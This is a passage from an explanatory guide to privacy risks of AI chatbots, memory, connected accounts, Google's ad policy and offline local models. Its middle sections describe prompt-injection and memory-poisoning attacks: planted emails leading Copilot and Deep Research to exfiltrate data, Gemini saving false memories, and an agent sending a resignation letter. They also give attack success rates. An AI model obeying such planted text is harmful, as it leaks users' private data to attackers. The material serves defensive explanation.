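If she sends the letter without reading it closely, the employer learns of a diagnosis that she mentioned only to find a train. The provider now has the diagnosis stored in the March chat, the note and the June chat.

Memory can also affect an answer without appearing in it. If the chatbot suggested office jobs instead, she would have little reason to connect the suggestion with a remark from three months earlier. On a service that can use memory to choose ads, as ChatGPT can for people with personalisation on, the note could also influence which ads she sees.

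A rule against saving health information would prevent this, but it would also remove a note she might want when she asks about a new medicine or a holiday without a car. Whether the note belongs in an answer depends on who will read the answer, and the software often can't detect who that is.

### What each kind of deletion removes

The table applies OpenAI's 2025 description of ChatGPT's memory to this example.

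| What she does | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Switches memory off | The use of memory in new chats and, within 30 days, the details drawn from past chats | Both chats, and the saved note, which comes back into use if she switches memory on again |
| Deletes the saved note | The note, apart from a log that OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days | Both chats, from which the service can pick up the fact again |
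| Deletes the March chat | That chat, normally within 30 days | The saved note and the June letter |
| Opens a temporary chat | Nothing already stored | Everything, although the temporary chat doesn't use it |

To remove the remark from her account, she has to delete the note, the March chat and the June chat. She can also tell the chatbot to forget the remark, but its confirmation is weak evidence that it has done so, so she should check the list in the settings. Claude's memory settings, introduced in 2025, have two easily confused options. One pauses memory but keeps what is stored, and the other erases it.

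Yang and colleagues point out that some services now let users export their memories and import them into another service. A user who has done this has to delete a memory from both services to remove it.

Removing names from stored text would still leave information that advertisers could use. Yang and colleagues removed identifying details from prompts, then tried to profile the writers using audience categories from the advertising industry. They still found an average of 1.93 categories per prompt. In one of their examples, a person gives their age, town and diagnosis and asks for a therapist nearby. The request itself reveals something about the person's mental health, and removing it would make the answer useless.

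### Facts that surface in the wrong setting

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models reveal personal details that are inappropriate for a task. The models were given invented users, each with more than 100 personal details, and tasks for which some of those details were necessary and others inappropriate. The worst model revealed up to 69 per cent of the details it should have left out.

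GPT-5 did much better on a single task, with a leak rate of 0.1 per cent. But the rate counts a detail as leaked if it appears even once, and it rose to 9.6 per cent over 40 tasks. When the researchers ran every task five times, it reached 25.1 per cent, because the model leaked different details for identical requests. A regular user could easily give an assistant 40 tasks in a month, so a low leak rate on one task is not very reassuring.

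Telling the models to respect privacy didn't solve the problem, because they then tended to share nearly everything or nearly nothing. The users were invented, though, and a service that retrieves only a few notes at a time may leak less.

*PersistBench* (2026) tested for a related failure, in which a memory from one part of someone's life affects an answer about another. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53 per cent. Everyday rates are probably lower because benchmarks like this one collect difficult cases, but the result suggests that the problem was common among models available in early 2026.

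### Notes that outsiders plant

Other people can sometimes write to the memory an assistant keeps about a user. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found were a commercial attempt to do this. In a February 2025 demonstration, the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked Google's Gemini to summarise a document containing planted instructions. After his next ordinary reply, Gemini saved false facts about him, including that he was 102 years old. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of such an attack as low. Gemini notifies users when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could catch a false one.

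Memory that several people share is more exposed to attack. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, tested assistants built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, including one that answered questions about hospital records. These assistants saved past requests as examples for later ones. An attacker who could only ask questions, like any other user, got misleading examples into the shared memory more than 95 per cent of the time. On most tasks, more than 70 per cent of the attacks then made the assistant give another user a wrong result, such as one based on the wrong patient's data.

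A follow-up, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory-Based LLM-Agents* (2026), found that the attack was much less effective when the memory already held many genuine examples. A new system with few users is therefore more vulnerable than an established one. Personal accounts at the large chat services don't share memories between users, so attackers have to reach those accounts through pages, emails and files.

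### Web search, email and logged-in browsers

For **web search**, ChatGPT rewrites a question as one or more queries and has sent these to partners such as Microsoft's Bing, with the user's general location but not their account details. Memory can add personal details to the queries. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants they'd like, and ChatGPT searches for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco. The search company learns a preference that the user didn't type that day, although it can't easily tell whose it is. When ChatGPT opens a site, the visit comes from OpenAI's servers, so the site's operator learns less than if the user had visited directly.

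**Email and file access** gives an AI company other people's information as well as the user's. An inbox contains messages from relatives, clients and colleagues who never agreed to have the company process them. It may also contain test results, password reset links and old arguments the user has forgotten. Google said on a help page from spring 2026 that human reviewers see some of the summaries and excerpts that its search service draws from connected email. It advised users not to connect apps containing confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but the people who wrote to those users can't make that choice.

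The privacy risk of connecting an email account also depends on whether the company receiving access already stores the mail. Connecting Gmail to Google Search changes what Google may do with messages it already has, while connecting Gmail to ChatGPT gives a second company access to them.

**Browser agents**, such as those in OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, read web pages and click and type for the user. They can work in the user's browser session, where the user may be logged in to a bank, an employer's systems and a doctor's website. Those sites receive the usual login cookies, and the agent's activity often looks the same as the user's. To choose its next click, the agent sends the page to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. If a patient asks the agent to change a medical appointment, the provider can therefore receive whatever else is on the page. Atlas has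 a logged-out mode, which is better for tasks that don't need an account.

### Add-ons for ChatGPT

OpenAI lets outside developers build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. Some contain Actions, which send information from the conversation to the developer's server or another company's. Jazlan and colleagues summarise two audits, which found that some Actions collected data that OpenAI's rules prohibit and that only 5.8 per cent of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected. For more than 37 per cent of GPTs, the researchers couldn't properly match the data sent with the developer's disclosures.

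Some Actions, including ones for advertising and analytics, appeared in many GPTs. Their operators could follow a user from a recipe GPT to a legal one, much as trackers follow people between websites. Actions in the same GPT can also receive data meant for each other. One audit estimated that this could give an Action up to 9.5 times as much data as it would have received on its own.

These Actions run on servers, so the browser test described earlier shows the user's message going to OpenAI but not where data goes after that. A user has to look at the names of the outside services the GPT contacts and decide whether the task is worth sharing data with them.

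### Profiles built from public traces

Web access also affects people who have never used a chatbot. For *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues built an agent called IcebergExplorer that starts with a person's name and workplace. It searches the web, picks promising results, extracts facts from pages and photos, and uses each new fact to write the next search.

The researchers tried it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and people checked every fact by hand.

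| Who searched | Facts per person | Share correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without web search | 4 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o with web search | 8 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |

The search with Gemini cost less than $3 per person. About seven of its 96 facts would have been wrong, which is a separate risk if an employer or landlord relies on them. Without web access, the model had almost no accurate information about these people (first row), which matters for anyone choosing a setup.

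Academics publish far more about themselves than most people, so the team repeated the test on 30 volunteers with more varied backgrounds. The agent, now using GPT-4.1, still found an average of 68 facts, and the volunteers confirmed 92 per cent as accurate. No single post revealed where one volunteer's family lived, the weekly journey there or roughly how much money the volunteer had to spend, but the agent worked these out by combining café visits near work, weekend posts from another city and restaurant reviews.

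A profile like this is useful to a seller. In blind comparisons, product suggestions based on the agent's findings received 87 per cent of volunteers' votes against suggestions made without any information about the volunteers. A small advertiser could therefore personalise a pitch without buying data from Google or Meta. However, the comparisons did not measure purchases.

The defences that Chen and colleagues tried mostly failed. Instructing the models to refuse tasks that invade privacy stopped almost none of the steps, probably because each step looks harmless alone. Planting misleading text on the target's own page worked at most 0.23 per cent of the time. Removing the sources worked better. When the team helped several volunteers ask publishers to delete pages, the publishers took down the originals and the copies.

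### Connected Gmail and Photos in Google's ads

Google launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes it as a way for people to link Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini, choosing which apps to connect. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* then announced that paying subscribers could connect Gmail and Photos to AI Mode, and that all US users could do so from March.

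At that time Google's privacy policy ruled out personalised ads based on the content of Gmail, Photos or Drive. The current *Privacy Policy*, which took effect on 16 October 2026, applies that rule "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to Google services that support personalised ads. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) sets the old and new sentences side by side.

The ad exception in Google's privacy policy applies only to adults who sign in to a personal account and choose to connect Gmail and Photos. But one connection opens both apps to all of Google's search services, including Maps, Shopping, Flights and the Discover news feed, according to *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), by a community group in Taiwan. The policy also names Drive, although users couldn't yet connect it to Search when the group checked on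 1 November.

Suppose a man has connected Gmail and asks AI Mode what to do in Lisbon next weekend. The software finds his hotel confirmation, summarises it and suggests places near the hotel. Google says it does not base ads directly on the inbox, but explains on its help page that Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from his email, and that "that same info may be used to show you ads". He could therefore see an ad for a restaurant near the hotel because of his booking, even though the restaurant never receives the booking.

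Google says in its answer about training models that the summary of an email may be the email itself when the email is short or especially relevant.

In March Google said that AI Mode would stay free of ads, for the time being, for people with Personal Intelligence switched on, but by October it was testing ads with them. It was also expanding AI Mode ads generally, to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions, according to Sood's *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (2026). Google won't use sensitive categories such as health, religion or sexual orientation to personalise ads, and advertisers can't open the connected apps, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026).

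To undo the connection, users can open the Google Account page, choose Data & privacy and then Personalization settings, and manage the recommendations in Search services. Gmail and Photos are listed there under Connected Content Apps, but disconnecting them is not the only step needed.

| What the user does | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects Gmail and Photos | New access by Search | Information already saved in Search Services History, which Google can still use for ads |
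| Deletes the original email or photo | Later use of that item | Any summary or excerpt already in the history |
| Deletes Search Services History | Use of the saved information | The connection, if it is still on |
| Turns off personalised ads in My Ad Center | Ads chosen from stored information | Connected apps may still supply AI Mode, and ads can match the current question |

It is safest to disconnect accounts from AI Mode before deleting the history, because AI Mode could otherwise start filling it again. Shah (2026) writes in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* that Google doesn't use data from the Gemini app's connections for ads, so people can keep those. Ghedin believes that data shared with Gemini can also be used for ads. The policy's wording allows either reading, so someone who wants to be certain should disconnect accounts from both AI Mode and Gemini.

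Connecting apps is opt-in, as Google stresses, but people who connected Gmail between January and mid-October did so under a policy that excluded ads based on it. The Verge reported that they may now see such ads. Shah doubts that most people would have agreed to the ad clause if Google had asked them about it separately. Sood (2026) writes in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that using someone's information to answer a question is different from using it to choose an ad, and that a person may welcome only the first.

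Before the change, Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told technology journalist Jared Newman that it was "unacceptable" that users couldn't easily find out whether the feature linked their email to ad targeting. The new policy is at least clearer on that point. The Taiwanese group had found no public response from data protection authorities by 1 November.

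TechSpot notes that Google used to scan free Gmail accounts to choose ads and stopped in 2017 after lawsuits and years of criticism. The new arrangement is narrower because it applies only to connected accounts and works through summaries. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a company's current ad policy is permanent when connecting an account that holds 15 years of mail.

### How planted text can steal data

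Access to a user's saved memories and connected accounts can help thieves as well as advertisers. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a page, email or file, and a model treats it as instructions. This can happen because the user's request, the company's instructions and the contents of a web page all reach the model as tokens in one context window. Training makes the model more likely to follow the right instructions but doesn't guarantee it.

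Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", pointed out in 2025 that data theft requires private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Email is an obvious way to send it, but opening a web address or loading an image also works, because the address can contain the stolen text.

| Setup | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search, no memory or accounts | Only what is in the chat | Yes | Yes |
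| Chatbot connected to email and the web | Yes | Yes, including any incoming message | Yes |
| Browser agent in the user's logged-in session | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offline model reading a downloaded file | Yes | Yes | No |

Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, although planted text can still distort a summary. Memory complicates this because it can carry planted instructions from a conversation with no private data into one with a lot of it.

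In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that attackers could exploit without any mistake by the victim. An attacker could send an ordinary-looking email to someone whose employer used Copilot. When that person later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search could retrieve the email along with confidential files. Text planted in the email could then lead Copilot to put details from those files into an image address, and the victim's browser would send them to the attacker by loading the image automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

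The company Radware found a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI fixed by September 2025. When a user asked the tool to go through a connected Gmail account, a planted email could make it send personal details to an outside address. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so it would not have appeared in the user's browser or on an employer's network. OpenAI restricted how ChatGPT could build web addresses, but Radware found a way around the restriction. The new attack could also save instructions to memory, so that the leak would continue in later chats. OpenAI fixed this second flaw in December.

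### How often the attacks work

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed attack success rates. In November 2025 it reported a test in which the security company Gray Swan gave attackers up to 100 attempts at each scenario.

| Model | Success after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

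If every attempt on Claude had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The measured rate was 63 per cent, which shows that attacks nearly always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. An attacker can send a hundred emails as easily as one.

An attack's success depends as much on the task as on the model. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding task. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent. Companies have since replaced all these models, so rates for today's assistants may be quite different, and are probably lower for the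 same attacks.

Attackers also adapt to defences. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. That December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In one of its tests, a user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter.

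Limiting what the software allows seems more dependable than training the model to be careful. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL system, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, while another, which can't use any tools, processes untrusted text. Ordinary code then checks where each piece of data came from before sending it anywhere. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. Most chat services ask the user to confirm risky actions, which helps only if people read the requests.

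### The same tools on a local model

The same analysis applies to a model running at home. An offline model can't send data out, but connecting it to tools through MCP, a standard that LM Studio supports, can give an attacker everything they need.

A web search tool on a local model can reveal more than the same search through ChatGPT. The search company usually receives the query directly from the user's computer, along with the home IP address and often a key that identifies the user's account. A tool that opens web pages shows each site the same address and passes the site's text to the model. Adding an email tool gives the model access to private data. Because no provider monitors the user's activity, none watches for attacks either.

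A connected tool may be malicious. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that an MCP tool for sending email through the Postmark service had begun secretly copying every message to its developer. The tool had gone through 15 earlier versions without doing this, and people were downloading it about 1,500 times a week. Because the tool copied the messages, running the model locally would have offered no protection.

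In early 2026, Koi checked 2,857 add-ons for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, and identified 341 as malicious, or about one in eight. Many of these tried to install software that steals passwords. Anyone who installs a malicious add-on gives a stranger's code access to the computer that was meant to keep their conversations private.

Memory can also be kept locally. The sample memory tool published with MCP stores its notes in a file on the user's computer, so no company receives them. A note can still leave the computer if the model later puts it into a search query, as ChatGPT can do with a saved preference.

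People who want to use a local model with both private files and the web can do so in separate sessions, one with the files and no network tools, and the other with web search and no files. The memory tool should stay off in both because it would carry notes from one to the other.

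## Running a model offline and checking that nothing leaves

A local model without web search, email or other tools needs the internet only to download the program and the model file. Most of the work is choosing a model small enough for the computer and checking what the program that runs it sends over the internet.

### Choosing a model that fits

Memory limits the size of the model a computer can run at a comfortable speed, because the whole model has to fit in the graphics card's own memory or, on recent Apple computers, in the memory that the processor and graphics chip share.

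A model's size depends on its number of parameters, which are the individual numbers in the weights, and on how many bits the file uses for each. Developers usually publish models at 16 bits per parameter, so one with 30 billion parameters takes 60 GB. Quantisation rounds the numbers to save space, at some cost in quality. At 4 bits each, the same model needs much less:

30 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 15 GB

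Real 4-bit files are larger, because they also store scaling factors and keep some weights at higher precision. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) gives the exact sizes of four models in Q4_K_M, the most common 4-bit format.

| Model | Parameters | Size at exactly 4 bits | Actual file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 4 billion | 2.0 GB | 2.8 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.5 billion | 3.8 GB | 5.3 GB |
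| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 5.6 GB |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 7.0 GB | 9.1 GB |

The actual files are 25 to 42 per cent larger than the simple calculation suggests, so a model with 30 billion parameters probably needs about 19 GB or a little more.

The conversation also takes up memory. A model processes text through a series of layers, each with several heads that work in parallel, comparing every token with the ones before it. For each earlier token, a head needs two short lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The program keeps these lists in a cache because recalculating them for every new token would be very slow.

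Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model has 48 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer and 128 numbers in each list. With a context window of 8,192 tokens and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes about 1.6 GB:

48 layers × 8 heads × 2 lists × 128 numbers × 8,192 tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 1.61 billion bytes

At WildChat's average message lengths, that window holds eleven questions with their answers. Discussing a 40-page contract might take 32,768 tokens, which would increase the cache to 6.4 GB. Ollama can store the cache at 8 bits instead of 16, which halves its size and usually has no noticeable effect on answers.

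The weights and the smaller cache need just over 20 GB, plus some memory for the program and the display. They fit on a graphics card with 24 GB but not on one with 16 GB.

If a model is too big for the graphics card's memory, the program can put part or all of it in the computer's ordinary memory, but the answers come more slowly. The computer reads nearly all the weights to produce each token. A desktop PC's ordinary memory supplies about 90 GB a second, so a 19 GB file allows fewer than five tokens a second, a little slower than most people read. The RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, reads about 1,000 GB a second, which allows about 50 tokens a second. Some models use only part of their weights for each token and run faster than this estimate.

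In late 2026, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B are reasonable choices for a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Qwen3.6 27B, at roughly 17 GB, suits a card with 24 GB.

### Downloading the model, and who records it

LM Studio's search finds models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and Ollama has its own library. The site that supplies the file receives the user's IP address and the name of the model, as well as the account name if the user has signed in, which some models require. LM Studio (2026) states in its desktop privacy policy that it anonymises model searches and uses them to measure which models are popular. Ollama's privacy policy lists IP addresses and model download metadata among the information it may collect.

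These records show that someone at a particular address probably runs a local model, and which one. A general-purpose model reveals little, but a model built for sexual role-play or for one illness could reveal an interest that the user wanted to keep private. A user can avoid this by downloading the file on another connection and copying it over on a USB stick. LM Studio supports this under the name sideloading.

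Users also have to trust the model file. Some older formats could contain code that ran as soon as a program opened them. GGUF, the format used by all the programs discussed here, is meant to hold data rather than code. Over 24 hours, Ibrahim and colleagues ran more than 12 million tests with malformed GGUF files, and none crashed the program or got past its checks. They caution that a finite test can't rule out flaws it didn't reach.

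Hugging Face publishes a SHA-256 hash of each large file. If the hash of the downloaded copy matches, the file arrived unaltered, but that doesn't show that the uploader is honest. It is safer to download from the model's developer or a well-known repackager than from an unknown account offering a modified version. A tampered model can't send data anywhere by itself, because it only produces text, but it could give bad advice. Even an untampered model keeps any brand preferences it learned in training.

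The program needs at least as much trust as the model, since it does run code. NewMaxx (2026) describes flaws in Ollama's Windows updater, disclosed in April 2026, that could let an attacker install code that runs silently. An offline computer can't receive a malicious update, but it also misses security fixes. The missing fixes matter little while the computer stays offline, because a remote attacker can't reach it. Someone who reconnects occasionally should update the program before doing anything else.

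### Choosing the program and switching off cloud features

LM Studio has a chat window and is the easiest to start with. Ollama runs in the background and answers requests from its own app, typed commands or other programs. llama.cpp, the engine both build on, works mainly from the command line.

Many programs send telemetry, meaning automatic reports to their makers about how people use them. LM Studio states that its desktop app has none, but the app contacts the company to check for updates every time it opens. That request includes the app version, the operating system and the IP address, so the company could see how often someone opens the app. The company says it does not track individuals. Ollama's policy allows it to collect the app version and the number of requests, but not their content.

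A person is more likely to lose privacy by picking a cloud model by mistake.

| Program | When it uses the network | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | Update checks, model searches, downloads of models and engines, and cloud features the user has bought | Don't buy or use cloud features, and block the program with a firewall |
| Ollama | Automatic updates on Mac and Windows, model downloads, cloud models and web search | Put `"disable_ollama_cloud": true` in the file `~/.ollama/server.json` and restart |
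| llama.cpp | Downloading a model that the user has requested by name | Start it with the `--offline` option |

Ollama's app once had a setting called "airplane mode", which hid cloud models but did not disconnect the computer. Ollama's *add ability to disable cloud* replaced it with a switch labelled "Cloud". With cloud features off, cloud models fail to run, and the program's log contains the line "Ollama cloud disabled: true". Debian's *llama-server* describes an `--offline` option for llama.cpp that makes the program use only files it has already downloaded.

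In July, LM Studio's maker introduced a newer app, Bionic (LM Studio, 2026). It can switch between local models, the user's other devices and cloud models, and it has built-in web search. The company promises not to retain cloud requests, but the original LM Studio is simpler for someone who wants everything to stay on one computer. Offline use does not require signing in to LM Studio's online Hub, and signing in creates a record of the account and its activity.

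Some people add a separate chat interface that runs in the browser. These interfaces often combine several components, each of which may have its own telemetry. Gradio, a common toolkit for building them, has included usage reporting, and its pages can load fonts from Google. Users have to turn this telemetry off separately from any in Ollama or LM Studio.

Other software on the computer may also capture the conversation. Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that running a model on the device does not make it private if the operating system gathers data from several apps and keeps it. They examined Microsoft's Recall, which regularly saves snapshots of the screen on the computer so that people can search their past activity. These snapshots can include the chat window of an offline model. A writing assistant that checks spelling online, or a clipboard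 that syncs between devices, could send the text off the computer as soon as it reconnects.

### Cutting the network and testing the setup

NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Run an OpenClaw Agent* (2026) treats a local model and a rule that blocks outgoing connections as two independent controls. This approach is sensible for ordinary chat programs too.

The quickest check is to turn on airplane mode, unplug any network cable (airplane mode switches off only wireless connections), restart the program and ask a question. If an answer appears, the model is running on the computer or on something physically attached to it.

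This check catches a cloud model chosen by mistake, but it can't show what happens when the connection returns. A program could store reports and send them later, as many apps do with usage statistics. Windows can also hold crash reports until it has a connection, and these may include fragments of the program's memory.

**A firewall rule** blocks the program while the rest of the computer stays online. Windows lets users block a chosen program's outgoing connections, although it allows them by default. The Mac's built-in firewall controls only incoming connections, so Mac users need an extra program such as LuLu or Little Snitch. On Linux, Ollama normally runs as a service, and two lines in the `[Service]` part of its settings confine it to the computer itself:

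`IPAddressDeny=any`
`IPAddressAllow=localhost`

The user should then try to download a model. If the download succeeds, the rule is not working. Even a working rule can miss a helper program, such as an updater that runs as a separate file. An update may also move the main program to a folder that the rule doesn't cover. Most operating systems look up internet addresses through a shared service, so a blocked program may still cause a lookup that reveals the name of the site it tried to reach.

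**A traffic capture**, which can be taken with the free program Wireshark, records every connection the computer makes. Unlike the browser test for chat websites, it usually shows where data went and how much was sent, but not what the data contained, because most programs encrypt their traffic. A 200-word prompt takes up only about a kilobyte and could easily fit inside an update check, so the tester has to account for every connection, not just the large ones.

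1. Record for ten minutes with the model program closed, to see what the computer sends anyway.
2. Open the program, ask several questions, leave it idle for an hour and close it, recording throughout.
3. Disconnect the computer, ask more questions and close the program. Start recording again, reconnect, and reopen the program. Any saved reports may go out now.
4. Look up the owner of each address that appeared only while the program was running.

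LM Studio's update check at launch should appear in the recording, which confirms that the capture is working. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that network traffic alone does not identify the program that sent it. On Windows, Microsoft's free Sysmon tool can log connections along with the program responsible. A capture can still miss a report that the program sends only once a month. Malicious software on the same computer could also hide its traffic from the capture, but recording at the router avoids this problem.

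Ibrahim and colleagues ran a stronger version of this test. They ran 205 Ollama sessions in an isolated network environment and saw no attempt to connect to the outside. If each session had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of making a connection, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 205 sessions, so the true rate was probably below 1.5 per cent. They also tested LM Studio and found no prompts leaving the computer. These results apply to the versions and settings they tested, and an update could change either program's behaviour.

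Anyone who needs more certainty can keep a computer that never reconnects, such as an old laptop with its wireless card removed, so that queued reports cannot be sent. The user can bring in new models by USB stick, but should be careful about plugging the stick back into an online computer.

### What stays on the computer

These checks don't detect what the program writes to the disk. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested how much an investigator could recover from each program after an ordinary shutdown. He entered the same ten prompts on Windows and Linux, using versions from August 2025.

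| Program | What he recovered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All prompts and answers, with times and model names | Nothing |
| Ollama | All prompts typed on the command line | The answers, and prompts sent from other apps |
| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the command that started the program | Anything typed after it had started in interactive mode |

LM Studio may also save the text of attached PDFs in its folder, where it can remain after the person deletes the original. Someone who deletes a sensitive medical letter but doesn't clear this folder may still have the letter's full text on disk.

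Ibrahim and colleagues found another copy in LM Studio's logs, which recorded prompts in plain text by default in the version they tested. Days later, the logs still contained prompts from earlier sessions. After they turned off `logSensitiveData` in `http-server-config.json` and restarted the program, they found no new prompts in the files they checked. They found no prompts in Ollama's files, which seems to conflict with Murtuza's result. The results probably differ because Ollama's history file records only what people type on the command line.

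Prompts also remain in the computer's working memory. After one answer, Ibrahim and colleagues found 13 or 14 copies of the prompt there. After twelve consecutive sessions, they could recover text from eleven. They wrote a patch that wiped some copies, but they could still recover text from the same eleven sessions. Running part of the model on the graphics card didn't prevent this either. After they shut down the program, they found nothing in the memory it had used, so closing the program is worthwhile.

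Operating systems also copy memory to the disk. A swap file, called a page file on Windows, holds data that doesn't fit in memory, and hibernation saves nearly everything in memory. Either can leave a prompt on the disk, even if the program never saved it. llama.cpp has an option that keeps the model's weights out of swap, but it doesn't necessarily keep the conversation out.

| What remains | How to remove or avoid it |
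|---|---|
| Chat history | Delete the files in `~/.lmstudio/conversations` or the file `~/.ollama/history` |
| Copies of documents | Empty `user-files` and `.internal/parsed-documents-cache` in LM Studio's folder |
| Program logs | Turn off `logSensitiveData`, restart LM Studio and delete the old logs |
| Text in memory | Close the program, not just its window |
| Swap and hibernation files | Encrypt the whole disk, and shut down instead of hibernating |
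| Backups | Exclude the program's folders, and delete older backups that include them |

An online backup service could upload every offline chat to another company, because LM Studio and Ollama keep their files in the user's home folder, which many backup programs copy in full. Firewall rules for either app would not stop this, because the backup program sends the files.

Full-disk encryption protects most of these traces if someone steals the computer while it is off. It does not protect them from malware running in the user's account or anyone who has the password. An employer that manages the computer may also be able to read the files, so a work laptop is a poor place for private chats even when it is offline.

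### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama and LM Studio can both act as servers, so someone can use a model on a home desktop from a phone. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting can open it to other devices on the home network and, if the router allows incoming connections, to anyone on the internet.

Many people have exposed their model servers to the internet, perhaps often without realising it. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning (The Hacker News, 2026). By one classification, 56 per cent were on networks such as those of home internet providers. About 48 per cent offered tools, which might let a stranger do more than generate text.

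Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 open Ollama servers and 1,221 running llama.cpp on 4 July 2026. The SentinelLABS figure is larger partly because it includes every server that appeared at least once, and 36 per cent appeared only once. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) put the number at about 300,000 in May. These figures differ too much to be more than a rough guide.

Ollama has no password by default, so anyone who finds an open server can run its models at the owner's expense. Cyera, a security company, found that an attacker could also read other people's conversations by sending three requests that made Ollama leak the contents of its memory, including prompts. Ollama fixed this in February 2026 with version 0.17.1, but NewMaxx notes that the release notes did not mention security, so many owners may not have known they needed to update.

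Separate access keys don't necessarily stop people who share a server, such as a family or small office, from seeing each other's conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues gave two people separate keys to a llama.cpp server that was set up to save conversations. One person could load the other's saved conversation in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model repeated a secret from it.

You can check a home setup by connecting a phone to the same Wi-Fi and entering the computer's local address followed by `:11434` in the browser. If the browser shows "Ollama is running", other devices on the network can reach Ollama. Repeating the test over mobile data with the home's public address shows whether devices outside the network can reach it.

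A model running offline on the user's computer also avoids a leak that encryption doesn't fully prevent, because it sends no packets over the network. Chat services often send an answer a few tokens at a time, and the sizes of the encrypted packets can reveal the lengths of the words. *Detecting Shadow AI* summarises an experiment in which researchers used these lengths to reconstruct 27 per cent of responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent. Several services have since added random padding to hide the sizes.

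### What the weights contain

Using a model does not change its weights, so someone who copied the model file from a computer after years of private chats would learn no more than by downloading the same file from Hugging Face. But if the user trains the model further on their own documents, the new weights may retain parts of those documents.

The weights can, however, contain text about other people. A model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data word for word, though most documents aren't stored this way. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, while the 4-bit version of its 70-billion-parameter model takes at least 35 GB. The file is well over a thousand times smaller than the training text, so it can hold only a small fraction of that text. The model is most likely to memorize passages that appear many times in the training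 data.

Researchers have extracted personal information in this way. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 samples that seemed likely to be memorised. They confirmed that 604 were, including 16 with private individuals' contact details. Some memorised passages had appeared in only one training document. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced memorised text, and for about $200 they collected more than 10,000 passages from its training data. Nearly 17 per cent of the responses they tested contained memorised personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

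More recent studies have focused on books because it is easier to check a model's output against a known text. In 2025, researchers estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, meaning that it would reproduce 50-token passages from that portion at least half the time. In January 2026, Stanford researchers reported extracting nearly the whole book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. Newer models can still memorise a great deal, but these results are weak evidence of how much personal data they contain, because a famous novel appears online far more often than a private person's address.

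A company can block a known extraction method on its own service, as OpenAI did after the repeated-word attack, but not on a model that people have already downloaded. Anyone can prompt the downloaded model for as long as they like, and the developer can't remove a person's details from every copy.

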